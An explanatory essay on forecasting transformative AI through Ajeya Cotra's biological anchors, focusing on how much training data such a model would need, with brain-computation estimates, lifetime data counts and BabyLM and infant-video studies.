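# Estimating how much training data transformative AI would need, and why data is harder to anchor than compute

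## What the estimate is for and how it is built

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters have tried to predict when it will arrive using expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models. In a compute-based model, the forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then the year in which a developer could afford that much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted by language models and checked by researchers, reports that the central estimates from compute-based models for human-level AI now fall in the 2030s.

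The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written when she was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She asked what it would take to train a single model that would cause a change on that scale if it were copied and used everywhere. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined the change as the economy growing ten times faster, doubling in two and a half years instead of the current twenty-five or so. This definition is only about the system's effects, not whether it has feelings or matches people at everything.

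Cotra was responding to an older kind of forecast. In the 1990s, she told Filan, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the computing power of the human brain, followed the falling price of computers, and expected human-level AI at about the time a machine as powerful as a brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Those forecasts tended to land between 2010 and 2030. In her view, they left out the large cost of finding the brain's program, without which a computer fast enough to run it is of little use. Machine learning finds the program through training, which requires data, so a forecast that includes this cost needs an estimate of how much data training would take.

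### What training consists of

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. During training, the network processes an example and produces an output, and an algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the output better. After enough repetitions on enough examples, the network becomes good at the task.

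A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. These totals are so large that forecasters write them as powers of ten and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude.

Language models read and write text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word. Most of their training is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The model acts, someone or something scores the result, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high scores more likely. Cotra's plan for automating customer-service calls uses both methods. The developer pretrains a model on internet text until it writes passable English, then continues training it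 on transcripts of real service calls. Then people rate the model's calls, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer uses reinforcement learning to raise the predicted ratings.

A data point is the amount of experience that yields one usable signal for changing the model. In pretraining, every token is a data point, because the model predicts it and the text immediately supplies the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the signal may arrive only at the end of a call or a game, in which case several minutes of experience make up a single data point. Two training runs with the same number of data points can therefore use very different amounts of experience and computation.

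### Why every compute estimate contains a data estimate

Training compute is the cost of processing one data point times the number of data points. For language models the cost per data point follows from the size of the model. In a simple network each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition whenever the network processes a token, which makes 2 FLOP. To find out which way to shift the parameters, the algorithm then has to work backwards through the network, at roughly twice the cost of the forward pass, or another 4 FLOP. Hence the usual rule:

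Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a small model with 1 billion parameters takes about 6 billion FLOP per token, so training it on 20 billion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the same model on twice as much text doubles the compute.

The rule works reasonably well for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, puts the actual figure at about 10^23. Parameter and token counts are on record for a model that already exists, but a forecaster has to supply both for a model that nobody has built. Even a forecast that gives only total compute implies an amount of data for any given model size.

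### The two halves of the forecast

An illustrated summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides Cotra's method into two questions. The first is how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. The second is how likely it is that someone could afford that much compute in a given year.

The affordability half rests on three trends. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given result. Better hardware makes each FLOP cheaper. Developers also become willing to spend more on a single training run, up to some limit set by the size of the economy. Cotra projected each trend forward and looked for the years when developers could afford the shrinking compute requirement. All three trends had a history to extrapolate from, but her forecast was still about twenty years too late, according to Astral Codex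 Ten.

The training requirement has no such history, because nobody had trained a transformative model and there was no series of past cases to extend. Cotra turned to the one known example of general intelligence, the human brain, and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. The question has no single answer, since it depends on what one counts as the brain's training. She set out six hypotheses, which she called biological anchors:

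- On the lifetime hypothesis, training takes roughly the computation that one human brain performs in growing from infancy to adulthood, with an allowance for less efficient human designs.
- On the short-horizon neural network hypothesis, the model is comparable in size to the brain, its need for data follows the trend in existing networks, and each data point lasts seconds or minutes.
- The medium-horizon hypothesis keeps the same model and the same trend but makes each data point last hours or days.
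- The long-horizon hypothesis stretches each data point to months or years, on the ground that some abilities show their worth only over such periods.
- On the genome hypothesis, the model computes about as fast as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and it learns from data points that last years.
- On the evolution hypothesis, training takes about as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons appeared.

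The lifetime and evolution hypotheses give the total computation directly, so their assumptions about data are implicit. For example, a lifetime's computation is the brain's computation per second multiplied by the number of seconds lived, and those seconds are the training experience. The other four hypotheses calculate the total from separate parts, including explicit assumptions about data.

Epoch AI gives several reasons for counting everything in compute. One is that many successful algorithms had been known for decades before there was enough computing power to make them work. Another is that FLOP are easy to count, whereas data has no standard unit. A token, a video frame, a game of chess and a year of schooling are all data, but there is no agreed way to convert between them.

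### The formula

For the neural network and genome hypotheses Cotra needed a way to put such unlike things on one scale. Her formula is:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. If a model runs on a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but also reads a thousand times faster than a person, it does about as much computation per subjective second as the person.

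H, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. H is very short if the test is whether the model predicts the next word correctly, but it could be a year if the test is whether a year-long research project succeeds, unless earlier signs of success can be used instead.

P is the parameter count. K and α come from a fitted curve that predicts how many data points a model needs from its parameter count. The data exponent, α, determines how steeply this number rises with model size. At α = 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times as many data points, and at any lower value it needs fewer than that. K is a constant that scales the whole curve.

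The units show how the parts fit. F is FLOP per subjective second, H is subjective seconds per data point, and K × P^α is a number of data points, so the product comes out in FLOP. F × H is the cost of one data point, and the formula is the same multiplication as the rule for language models, in a form that also covers data points longer than a token. (As written it has no separate factor for the backward pass, which would roughly triple the total. Next to the other uncertainties that is small.)

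Cotra works one case through. She asks what it would cost to train a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. This is meta-learning, training a model so that it can itself learn new skills quickly. She takes H to be one subjective hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds, on the thought that people need hours to get good at a new game. For the model she assumes something between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. With her fitted values of K and α, 1,700 and 0.8, such a model needs about 65 billion data points. Multiplying everything out gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. (The report prints the calculation with 10^11 where P should stand, but the total matches 3 billion parameters.)

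Each of the 65 billion data points is an hour of play, so together they amount to more than seven million years.

The example also suggests reading the formula as an amount of experience multiplied by a rate of computation. H × K × P^α is how much experience, in subjective seconds, the model needs before it performs well, and F is how much it computes per subjective second. H, K and α therefore all concern data, and P also affects the data requirement because the number of data points needed, according to the fitted curve, depends on it.

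The brain informs only some of these quantities. Cotra bases F on an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, then derives P for her neural network hypotheses from F and the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. An error in the brain estimate therefore affects the total twice, and she reckons that a tenfold change in F changes training compute about a hundredfold. No measurement of a brain yields K or α, which she fitted to machine learning results, and H is largely a matter of judgement. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers by Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reports that the technical reviewers found the same issue, how much computation each "try" at a task would take, the most contentious part of the analysis.

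### Data required and data available

The formula estimates only how much data a transformative model would need. Whether that much data of the right kind exists or could be made is a separate question, and the answer depends on things the formula leaves out, such as how much text people have written, what companies have recorded, and which tasks a computer can simulate and score.

Mistakes on the two questions also have different effects. If the estimate of the need is wrong, the compute total and the projected date will be wrong too. If the supply falls short, the training run cannot take place, even if the total is correct and the developer has plenty of money. Cotra's probability that at least one of the hypotheses will work out assumes that developers have the "requisite data and environments", an environment being the real or simulated setting in which a model acts and is scored. She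 told Filan that a lack of either could make transformative AI arrive later than her model implied, even once the computation was affordable. Karnofsky similarly worries that it may be prohibitively difficult for the developer to give the model a huge number of tries at the task that matters, which the training requires.

The video game case shows how wide the gap can be. A large company could have paid $200 million at 2020 prices, but it would have been harder to obtain seven million years of play on games varied enough that the model must keep learning something new. Software could generate the play, which is the great attraction of reinforcement learning. The supply of data there depends less on what people have already written than on whether someone can build a suitable environment.

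Running an environment also takes computation, but the formula has no term for it. A comment under the forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* reproduces Cotra's defence of the omission. She argued that environments made of text, images, audio or video take negligible computation compared with a large model. Game engines at the time used about as much computation as the models playing the games, so including them would only double the total. She was less sure about rich simulated worlds with complex physics or other creatures, though she still thought the model would probably account for most of the computation.

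Long tasks are harder to supply for training than games are. The forum essay *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues that a shortage of data for training AI systems to work reliably on projects that last months could delay the events forecast in *AI 2027* by years, perhaps by decades. In that forecast, AI systems become superhuman programmers, which would require this ability, and then take over AI research.

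## Setting the size of the model from the brain

For the brain estimate behind F, Cotra drew on work by Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a brain can perform, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts, mostly neuroscientists. His figure is a sufficient amount of computation and may be well above the minimum. He compares his position to that of someone who wants to build a brick bridge and knows of only one bridge like it. Counting the bricks in the old bridge gives a number that is enough for a new one, but a better design might need far fewer.

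### Four ways to estimate the brain's computation

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts events in the brain. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and they connect at junctions called synapses. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses, and each synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. Most estimates of the number of synapses fall between 10^14 and 10^15.

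Firing rates are harder to estimate, because recordings tend to pick out the most active cells, but the brain's energy use helps to limit the range. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore assumes 0.1 to 1 spike per second, well below the 100 that some older estimates used. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. At the low end he allows 1 FLOP for each, since the computer may only have to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. At the high end he allows 100, which gives a total range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He finds it plausible that this range also covers learning, and that the brain's other kinds of signalling would add comparatively little.

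The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose task a computer can already do. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina, a thin layer of neural tissue in the eye, takes about 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. In 2019 Eric Drexler made a similar comparison with programs that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would suffice. Carlsmith trusts these figures less because the retina may not be representative of the rest of the brain, and because neuroscientists do not know exactly what a program would have to do to match the visual cortex, the other region he considers.

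Physics gives an upper limit on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020) explains. From the brain's power use of about 20 watts, Anders Sandberg calculated that it can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 information-erasing operations per second. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, but he doubts that matching the brain would take more than this.

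One can also measure how fast the brain moves information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark for communication within computers, and puts the brain at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. In a small sample of computers, the ratio between TEPS and FLOP/s was fairly steady. If brains have the same ratio, that range converts to roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports this estimate without having checked it.

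Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. He notes that neuroscience has no consensus on the question and that the experts he happened to interview may lean towards low numbers. If he is right, computers were fast enough to match the brain before anyone had the software to do it. In 2020, a single graphics chip costing about $10,000 already ran at 10^14 FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, ran at 4 × 10^17.

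### What counts as an operation

Most of the disagreement is about how much of a neuron's activity a computer would have to reproduce. Adding one number per spike leaves out, for example, how the flow of ions into the receiving cell rises and fades over some milliseconds after a spike arrives. Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike for that alone. Many brain simulations also update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived, which takes far more compute because synapses are idle most of the time.

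A simulation must also work out whether each neuron fires. This could take a lot of compute even though neurons are thousands of times rarer than synapses, because the simulation may have to do it a thousand times a second or more, and models of a single neuron differ enormously in how much compute they need. The table multiplies out the compute figures that Carlsmith reports, assuming 10^11 neurons for the last three rows.

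| What the computer works out | Cost | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Each spike at a synapse, as one addition | 1 FLOP per spike | 10^13 to 10^15 |
| Each spike at a synapse, with a margin for complications | 100 FLOP per spike | 10^15 to 10^17 |
| Every synapse, once a millisecond | 1 FLOP per update | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Each neuron's firing, by a very simple model | 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron | about 10^15 |
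| Each neuron's firing, by the classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations | about 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron | about 10^17 |
| Each neuron's firing, by recent deep neural networks | 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron | 10^18 to 10^21 |

The high estimates in the table may overstate how much computation is needed. A large network that accurately predicts a neuron's spikes shows that the computation it uses is sufficient, but a much smaller network may later do the same job. Nobody can yet show that the low estimates are sufficient, though. For most neurons, researchers do not know what task the cell contributes to, so they cannot check whether a simplified version still does it. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet in 2020 no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

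Carlsmith noticed that experts tend to differ in where they put the burden of proof. Some begin with a simple model that has had some success and ask for evidence that it needs more detail. Others assume that biological detail matters until someone shows that a simulation can work without it. Because there is so little evidence, an expert's answer depends largely on which assumption they start with.

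Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central number. They are also unsure how closely an artificial system would have to follow the brain, and give only an 80% chance that its requirement will fall within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. Because F affects Cotra's total twice, replacing Carlsmith's figure with theirs would raise her training requirement at least a billionfold.

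### From the brain to a model

Cotra took 10^15 FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain and assumed a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. The factor of ten is her judgement of how 2020 neural network designs compare with the brain's.

Cotra had some guidance from Paul Christiano, a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, who had compared human artefacts with natural ones that do the same work, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. A dialysis machine, for instance, uses a few hundred times as much power as a kidney. Cotra summarises his results as showing that the artefacts tend to be about one to three orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts in energy use, and about three to five in manufacturing cost.

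Her analogy compares the computation a brain performs each second to the energy an organ uses while it works, and the computation a brain performs while growing up to the energy needed to make the organ. So running a model might take 10 to 1,000 times the brain's computation, and training one might take 1,000 to 100,000 times the computation of a human lifetime. Her factor of 10 for running a model is at the favourable end of its range, and the middle would be a factor of 100.

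It is hard to say how far the analogy holds. An engineer can learn something about pumps and membranes from a dialysis machine's power consumption, but that is only distantly related to the number of FLOP a program needs. Comparing computer chips with brains does not solve the problem, because calculating a brain's FLOP/s per watt requires an estimate of its FLOP/s. The result would also describe the efficiency of the hardware, whereas Cotra needs the efficiency of the program that runs on it.

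### From computation to parameters

Cotra then used two quantities to estimate how many parameters a model would have if it performed 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. The first is the number of FLOP a network performs per parameter in a forward pass, a single run from input to output. In typical designs this is between 1 and 100. A simple network performs about 2, while the convolutional networks common in image processing perform more because they use each parameter many times. Within one family of designs, the ratio stays roughly constant as the network grows, so Cotra applied it to a model far larger than any that existed.

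The other quantity is how many forward passes the model makes per second when it works at human speed. Cotra settled on 0.1 to 10, for three reasons:

- If parameters play roughly the part of synapses, the model should use each one about as often as a synapse receives a spike, which she puts at 0.1 to 2 times a second.
- People speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4 and type slightly more than 1, so a model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes a second to keep up.
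- Human reaction times run from about 250 milliseconds down to 100 for fighter pilots and the best video game players, so a model that had to react as fast would need 4 to 10 passes a second.

Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and a model running on 10^16 would then have anywhere from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra expected developers to aim for the smaller counts, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data. She therefore divided by about 30, somewhat above the middle of the range on a scale of powers of ten:

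10^16 ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10^14 parameters

That is about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3 had. With her data exponent of 0.8, a model at the top of the range around this estimate would need about 1,600 times as many data points as one at the bottom, although both perform the same computation per second.

Cotra points out that 3 × 10^14 is slightly below the number of synapses in the human brain. The match is only somewhat reassuring, because her calculation was likely to give a number near the synapse count anyway. Carlsmith's main method estimates the brain's FLOP/s by multiplying the number of synapses by how often they receive spikes and by the FLOP needed for each spike. Cotra then divides by a rate of use that she justifies partly from the same spikes.

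A model also doesn't have to keep to the usual ratio of computation to parameters. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, performed an enormous amount of computation with few learned parameters. Google's GShard does little computation per parameter because it is a mixture of experts, a design in which each forward pass uses only a small fraction of the parameters. Under Cotra's own genome hypothesis, the model has far fewer parameters and performs millions of FLOP per parameter at each step.

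### Four tests of an anchor

A forecaster can ask four questions about any biological anchor. They apply equally to the quantities Cotra and Carlsmith use for computation and to those that might serve for data, though the checklist is not theirs.

1. Do the brain and the machine share a unit?
2. Can somebody measure the quantity in living things today?
3. Do independent methods of estimating it agree?
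4. Is there a known conversion from what nature does to what engineers can do?

FLOP are a fairly good unit for measuring brain computation. Developers routinely count a model's FLOP, and Carlsmith's question, how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does, makes sense even though neurons do not perform arithmetic on stored numbers. But he cannot determine from the brain how many FLOP to allow for each spike, so he uses a range of 1 to 100. FLOP/s also leave out memory and the speed at which a machine moves data, either of which can limit a real computer.

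Biologists can count synapses in tissue samples and record spikes, and the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire on average. The number of synapses and the average firing rate are each still uncertain by about a factor of ten. No instrument measures the remaining factor, the amount of computation each spike requires, because it depends on which details of a neuron matter to what the brain can do.

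The methods agree, but only loosely. Carlsmith's count of spikes, the comparisons with working programs and the communication estimate all fall between about 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and the energy limit is well above them. Many of the published estimates are also less independent than they appear. At least nine of those Carlsmith reviews multiply synapses by firing rate in much the same way, so if that approach is wrong, all of them are. Estimates that include more biological detail vary much more. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's figures for emulating a brain range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules.

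Brain computation is weakest as an anchor when it is converted from nature to engineering. Cotra's factor of ten is a judgement, supported by a brief survey of artefacts that mostly do not compute anything. The step from FLOP to parameters relies on how designers typically built networks in 2020. For training, the same survey suggests a wider gap, and the brain's computation also has to be multiplied by a length of experience.

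## Counting the data in a human lifetime

A person becomes a competent adult on one lifetime of experience, so one way to estimate how much data a transformative model would need is to count what a lifetime contains. Cotra's lifetime hypothesis counts it in seconds. She allows a billion of them, about 32 years, for an intelligent person to get from infancy to peak productivity, and multiplies by her central estimate of the brain's computation:

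10^9 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^24 FLOP

This total is only about ten times the compute used in the largest training run of 2019, which produced AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Cotra doubted that a developer could train a transformative model with that little compute, so she multiplied the total by 1,000, which moved her median to 10^27 FLOP. She gave that factor a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude.

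She then lowered the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford, reasoning that if so little were enough, some company would have trained a transformative model by then. She gave no probability to amounts below the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with the largest cuts at the low end. This removed about 30% of the hypothesis's probability and raised its median to about 10^28 FLOP. She gave the lifetime hypothesis a weight of 5% in her overall forecast.

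### Why Cotra multiplied by a thousand

Cotra says she chose the factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", but she had several reasons for making it large. The main one was that existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets. At a human reading speed of about three tokens a second, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would take 100 billion seconds to read, or about 100 lifetimes of nonstop reading. AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play, and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 200. None of these systems was close to transformative, and she expected larger models to need even more data.

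She also thought babies might have a head start, because evolution may have given them a rough grasp of faces, how objects move and how languages work. Researchers might need extra computation to find out how to build the same knowledge into a model, or the model might have to spend part of its training learning it. Her other reasons, from elsewhere in her forecast, were the comparison of artefacts with natural organs and the double effect that a model's computation per second has on its training compute.

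Cotra gave the hypothesis a weight of only 5% because of the argument about what companies could already afford, and because of evidence that models consistently need many more examples than people to learn a task. The hypothesis also conflicts with her fitted curve for data, which predicts that a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. A person who received one usable signal every second would have 10^9 by the age of 32, and the model would need about 650,000 times as many.

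Cotra saw two ways the hypothesis could still be true. The model might be far smaller than a brain, running on 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, and learn from data points only 1 to 10 seconds long. She found this unlikely because it would mean human designs were already much more efficient than the brain. Alternatively, researchers might find a way within two to five years to train a brain-sized model on far less data than the trend predicts, but she knew of no plausible way to do this.

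### One life in several units

Cotra's billion seconds are easy to count, but the amount of data that arrives each second depends heavily on what one measures.

Words are the obvious unit for comparing a person's data with a language model's. Children hear about 50 million words by the age of five, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). At the same rate, a person would hear about 320 million words in 32 years. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, which is about 700 times as many. This ratio is seven times Cotra's because she imagines a person who reads without stopping, while real people spend much of their time neither reading nor listening.

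Newer models train on trillions of words. In a 2023 paper, the developmental psychologist Michael Frank estimated that language models receive about 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language data as children. The figures above are roughly consistent with his estimate, since one trillion words is 20,000 times what a five-year-old has heard.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister measured behaviour instead. They estimate that people's actions carry about 10 bits of information a second, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A very fast typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, and each letter of English carries only about one bit because the letters before it make it easy to guess. At 10 bits a second, a billion seconds of behaviour contains 10^10 bits, a little over a gigabyte.

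The senses take in far more. The optic nerves carry about 10^7 bits a second from the eyes to the brain, or 10^16 bits over the same period. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who argues that text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence, uses a similar rate to estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes. A child of that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and 10^7 bits a second for that long comes to nearly 10^14 bytes.

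| What is counted | Rate | Total over 10^9 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard | 10 million a year | 3 × 10^8 words |
| Text read without a break | 3 tokens a second | 3 × 10^9 tokens |
| Behaviour | 10 bits a second | 10^10 bits |
| Signals from the eyes | 10^7 bits a second | 10^16 bits |

The choice of unit even affects whether people appear to learn from less data than machines do. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 16 bits are enough to store each one, and its training text comes to about 5 × 10^12 bits. That is about 500 times the data in a lifetime's behaviour, but only one part in 2,000 of what the eyes send to the brain over a lifetime. The optic nerves carry as much data as GPT-3's training text in less than six days.

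Neither figure in bits counts data points. Most of what the eyes send is repetition, because a room looks much the same from one moment to the next. The figure of ten bits a second describes behavior, and people may learn a good deal that never affects what they do. Comparing a life with a training run would require knowing how often the brain receives a signal it can learn from, which nobody has measured.

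### Language models with a child's share of words

Researchers can also give a model as many words as a child gets and see what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, does this by limiting training text to 100 million words in its main track and 10 million in a smaller one. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on the first round, states that the winners did better on the competition's tests than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on far more text.

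*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the third round, for which the organisers supplied a collection of 100 million words. It included 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified version of Wikipedia. Entrants could use other text if they kept to the same word limit. For the first time, the organisers also limited training to the equivalent of ten passes over the text. They tested the models on grammar, on tasks such as working out whether one sentence follows from another, and on how well their predictions matched human behaviour, including how long people take to read each word.

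No competition entry in the 100-million-word track beat the strongest baseline, a version of the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT. The baseline averaged 43.5 across all the tests, and the best entry averaged 36.6. In the 10-million-word track, the best models averaged 42.3, close to the best result with ten times as many words. The average combines several kinds of score, so it doesn't measure how close the models came to human performance.

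Grammar tests allow a more direct comparison. BLiMP, the most common one, consists of 67,000 sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-BERT, the best model in their review, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and children reach adult-like grammar at about age five.

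By this measure, the remaining gap between models and people is small, but the comparison favours the models in two ways. The models in the review made between 3 and 10 passes over their training text, whereas a child hears each sentence once. A third of GPT-BERT's training text also came from Cosmopedia, a collection generated by another language model that was trained on far more than 100 million words.

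The models do worse on the constructions that linguists argue about. To turn "the boy who is smiling is tired" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner who used the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would get most short sentences right but this one wrong. Children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet they learn the correct one. In the experiments that Bazin and colleagues review, models trained on fewer than 100 million words barely beat chance at forming such questions, and increasing the training data from 10 million to 50 million words did not help.

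Charpentier and colleagues found another gap when they looked into testing the models by prompting alone, which means giving the task in the input text with no worked examples or extra training. Large language models can often pick up a task from the prompt, an ability called in-context learning, but the BabyLM models could not do it reliably. Earlier research had found that the mechanisms behind this ability form only after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Ten passes over 100 million words amount to about 1.3 billion tokens.

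A language model can learn most ordinary grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but it seems to need more before it can learn new tasks quickly, as a child does. This matters for the lifetime hypothesis because in-context learning is a form of meta-learning, and Cotra thought meta-learning was the most likely reason a transformative model would need long training.

Frank suggested that children might manage with fewer words because they also learn from their other senses and from talking with people. The third BabyLM round tried both ideas, with one track in which a larger model could correct or score the small model's writing and another that added images to the text. The first track's winner narrowly beat its own baseline, but models that only read text generally did better. The image track had a single entry, which scored below the organisers' baselines. These were early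 attempts to imitate conditions that are hard to reproduce, so they provide little evidence about how much conversation and vision help a child.

The kind of text also seemed to matter less than one might expect. GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, scored the same on BLiMP whether it trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same number of words from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues conclude from this and similar results that children and language models probably learn differently. If they are right, even an exact count of the words a child hears would not show how many a model needs. The 2026 round, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), keeps the 100-million-word limit and adds a track for models trained on several languages.

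### Models trained on what infants see

Other researchers have fixed small cameras to infants' heads and trained models on the recordings. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video and sound from a single child to train a version of CLIP, a design that learns to match pictures with accompanying words. The model learned to connect words with the objects they name. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), which introduces a test for such models, says the experiment showed that this learning is possible from an infant's natural experience, but notes open questions about how robust and general the learning is.

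The 61 hours came from SAYCam, a set of about 400 hours of recordings from three children. *EgoBabyVLM* uses BabyView, a newer set with 863 hours, to train both a CLIP-style model and one that generates text about visual input. BabyView is the largest collection of its kind, but 863 hours is only about 5% of the time a four-year-old has been awake. If a model trained on it performs worse than a child, the reason may be too little training data.

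How a child's experience is arranged may matter as well as how much of it there is. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) draws on recordings that 100 families made at home, with infants aged from three weeks to two years. It examines eight categories of mealtime objects and proposes that infants learn to recognise a whole category from few examples because they see the same individual objects again and again. Each family aimed to record 6 to 8 hours at 30 frames a second. Eight hours is 864,000 images, but an infant may see only a few different cups in them. The estimate of the child's data could therefore be hundreds of thousands or a handful, depending on whether one counts images or distinct cups.

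### How much a newborn already has

Frank's remaining explanation is that children start with some built-in knowledge. In linguistics, the argument goes back to Noam Chomsky, who held that children hear too little language to work out its grammar from scratch, so some of it must be built in. Several writers have claimed that language models refute him, since they learn grammar without built-in rules. Bazin and colleagues reject that conclusion because models do consistently well on grammar tests only after training on far more words than a child hears. They add that the results don't prove Chomsky right either, since a better-designed model might learn from less.

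If a newborn's brain already contains a great deal of information, evolution is like pretraining and the billion seconds of a human life are more like fine-tuning, the short extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The brain may also generate some of its own training data. In young mammals, waves of activity cross the retina before the eyes can see, and some researchers think these waves prepare the visual system for what it will see later. The lifetime total leaves out whatever evolution contributed, which a developer starting from random parameters would have to supply.

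Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a position in between. Its author suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions into the brain. A cost function is the score that training tries to improve, so evolution would have supplied the goals of learning and left most of the content to experience. The article also describes the theory of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which works a bit like a neural network that starts with random parameters, and a steering subsystem, which directs what the first one learns.

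If this is right, a human lifetime could contain nearly all the data the learning subsystem needs, and a developer would not have to repeat all of evolution's work. But the developer would still need a steering system that produced comparable results, and would not learn how to build one from recordings of an infant's experience.

### The case for comparing models with a lifetime

Byrnes thinks the lifetime hypothesis deserves much more than 5%, at least on certain assumptions. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (Byrnes, 2021), he supposes that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from those used in deep neural networks, and that researchers will eventually work it out. He says he doesn't exactly believe all of this but adopts it to see what would follow. Cotra had set such breakthroughs aside in her forecast.

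On these assumptions, most of her objections are much weaker. Her fitted curve describes neural networks, and there is no reason to expect a different algorithm to follow it. Companies had not trained a cheap transformative model because nobody had discovered the algorithm for it. The fact that GPT-3 was trained on a hundred lifetimes of text would also be irrelevant, since an algorithm that learned as the brain does should need about as much data as the brain.

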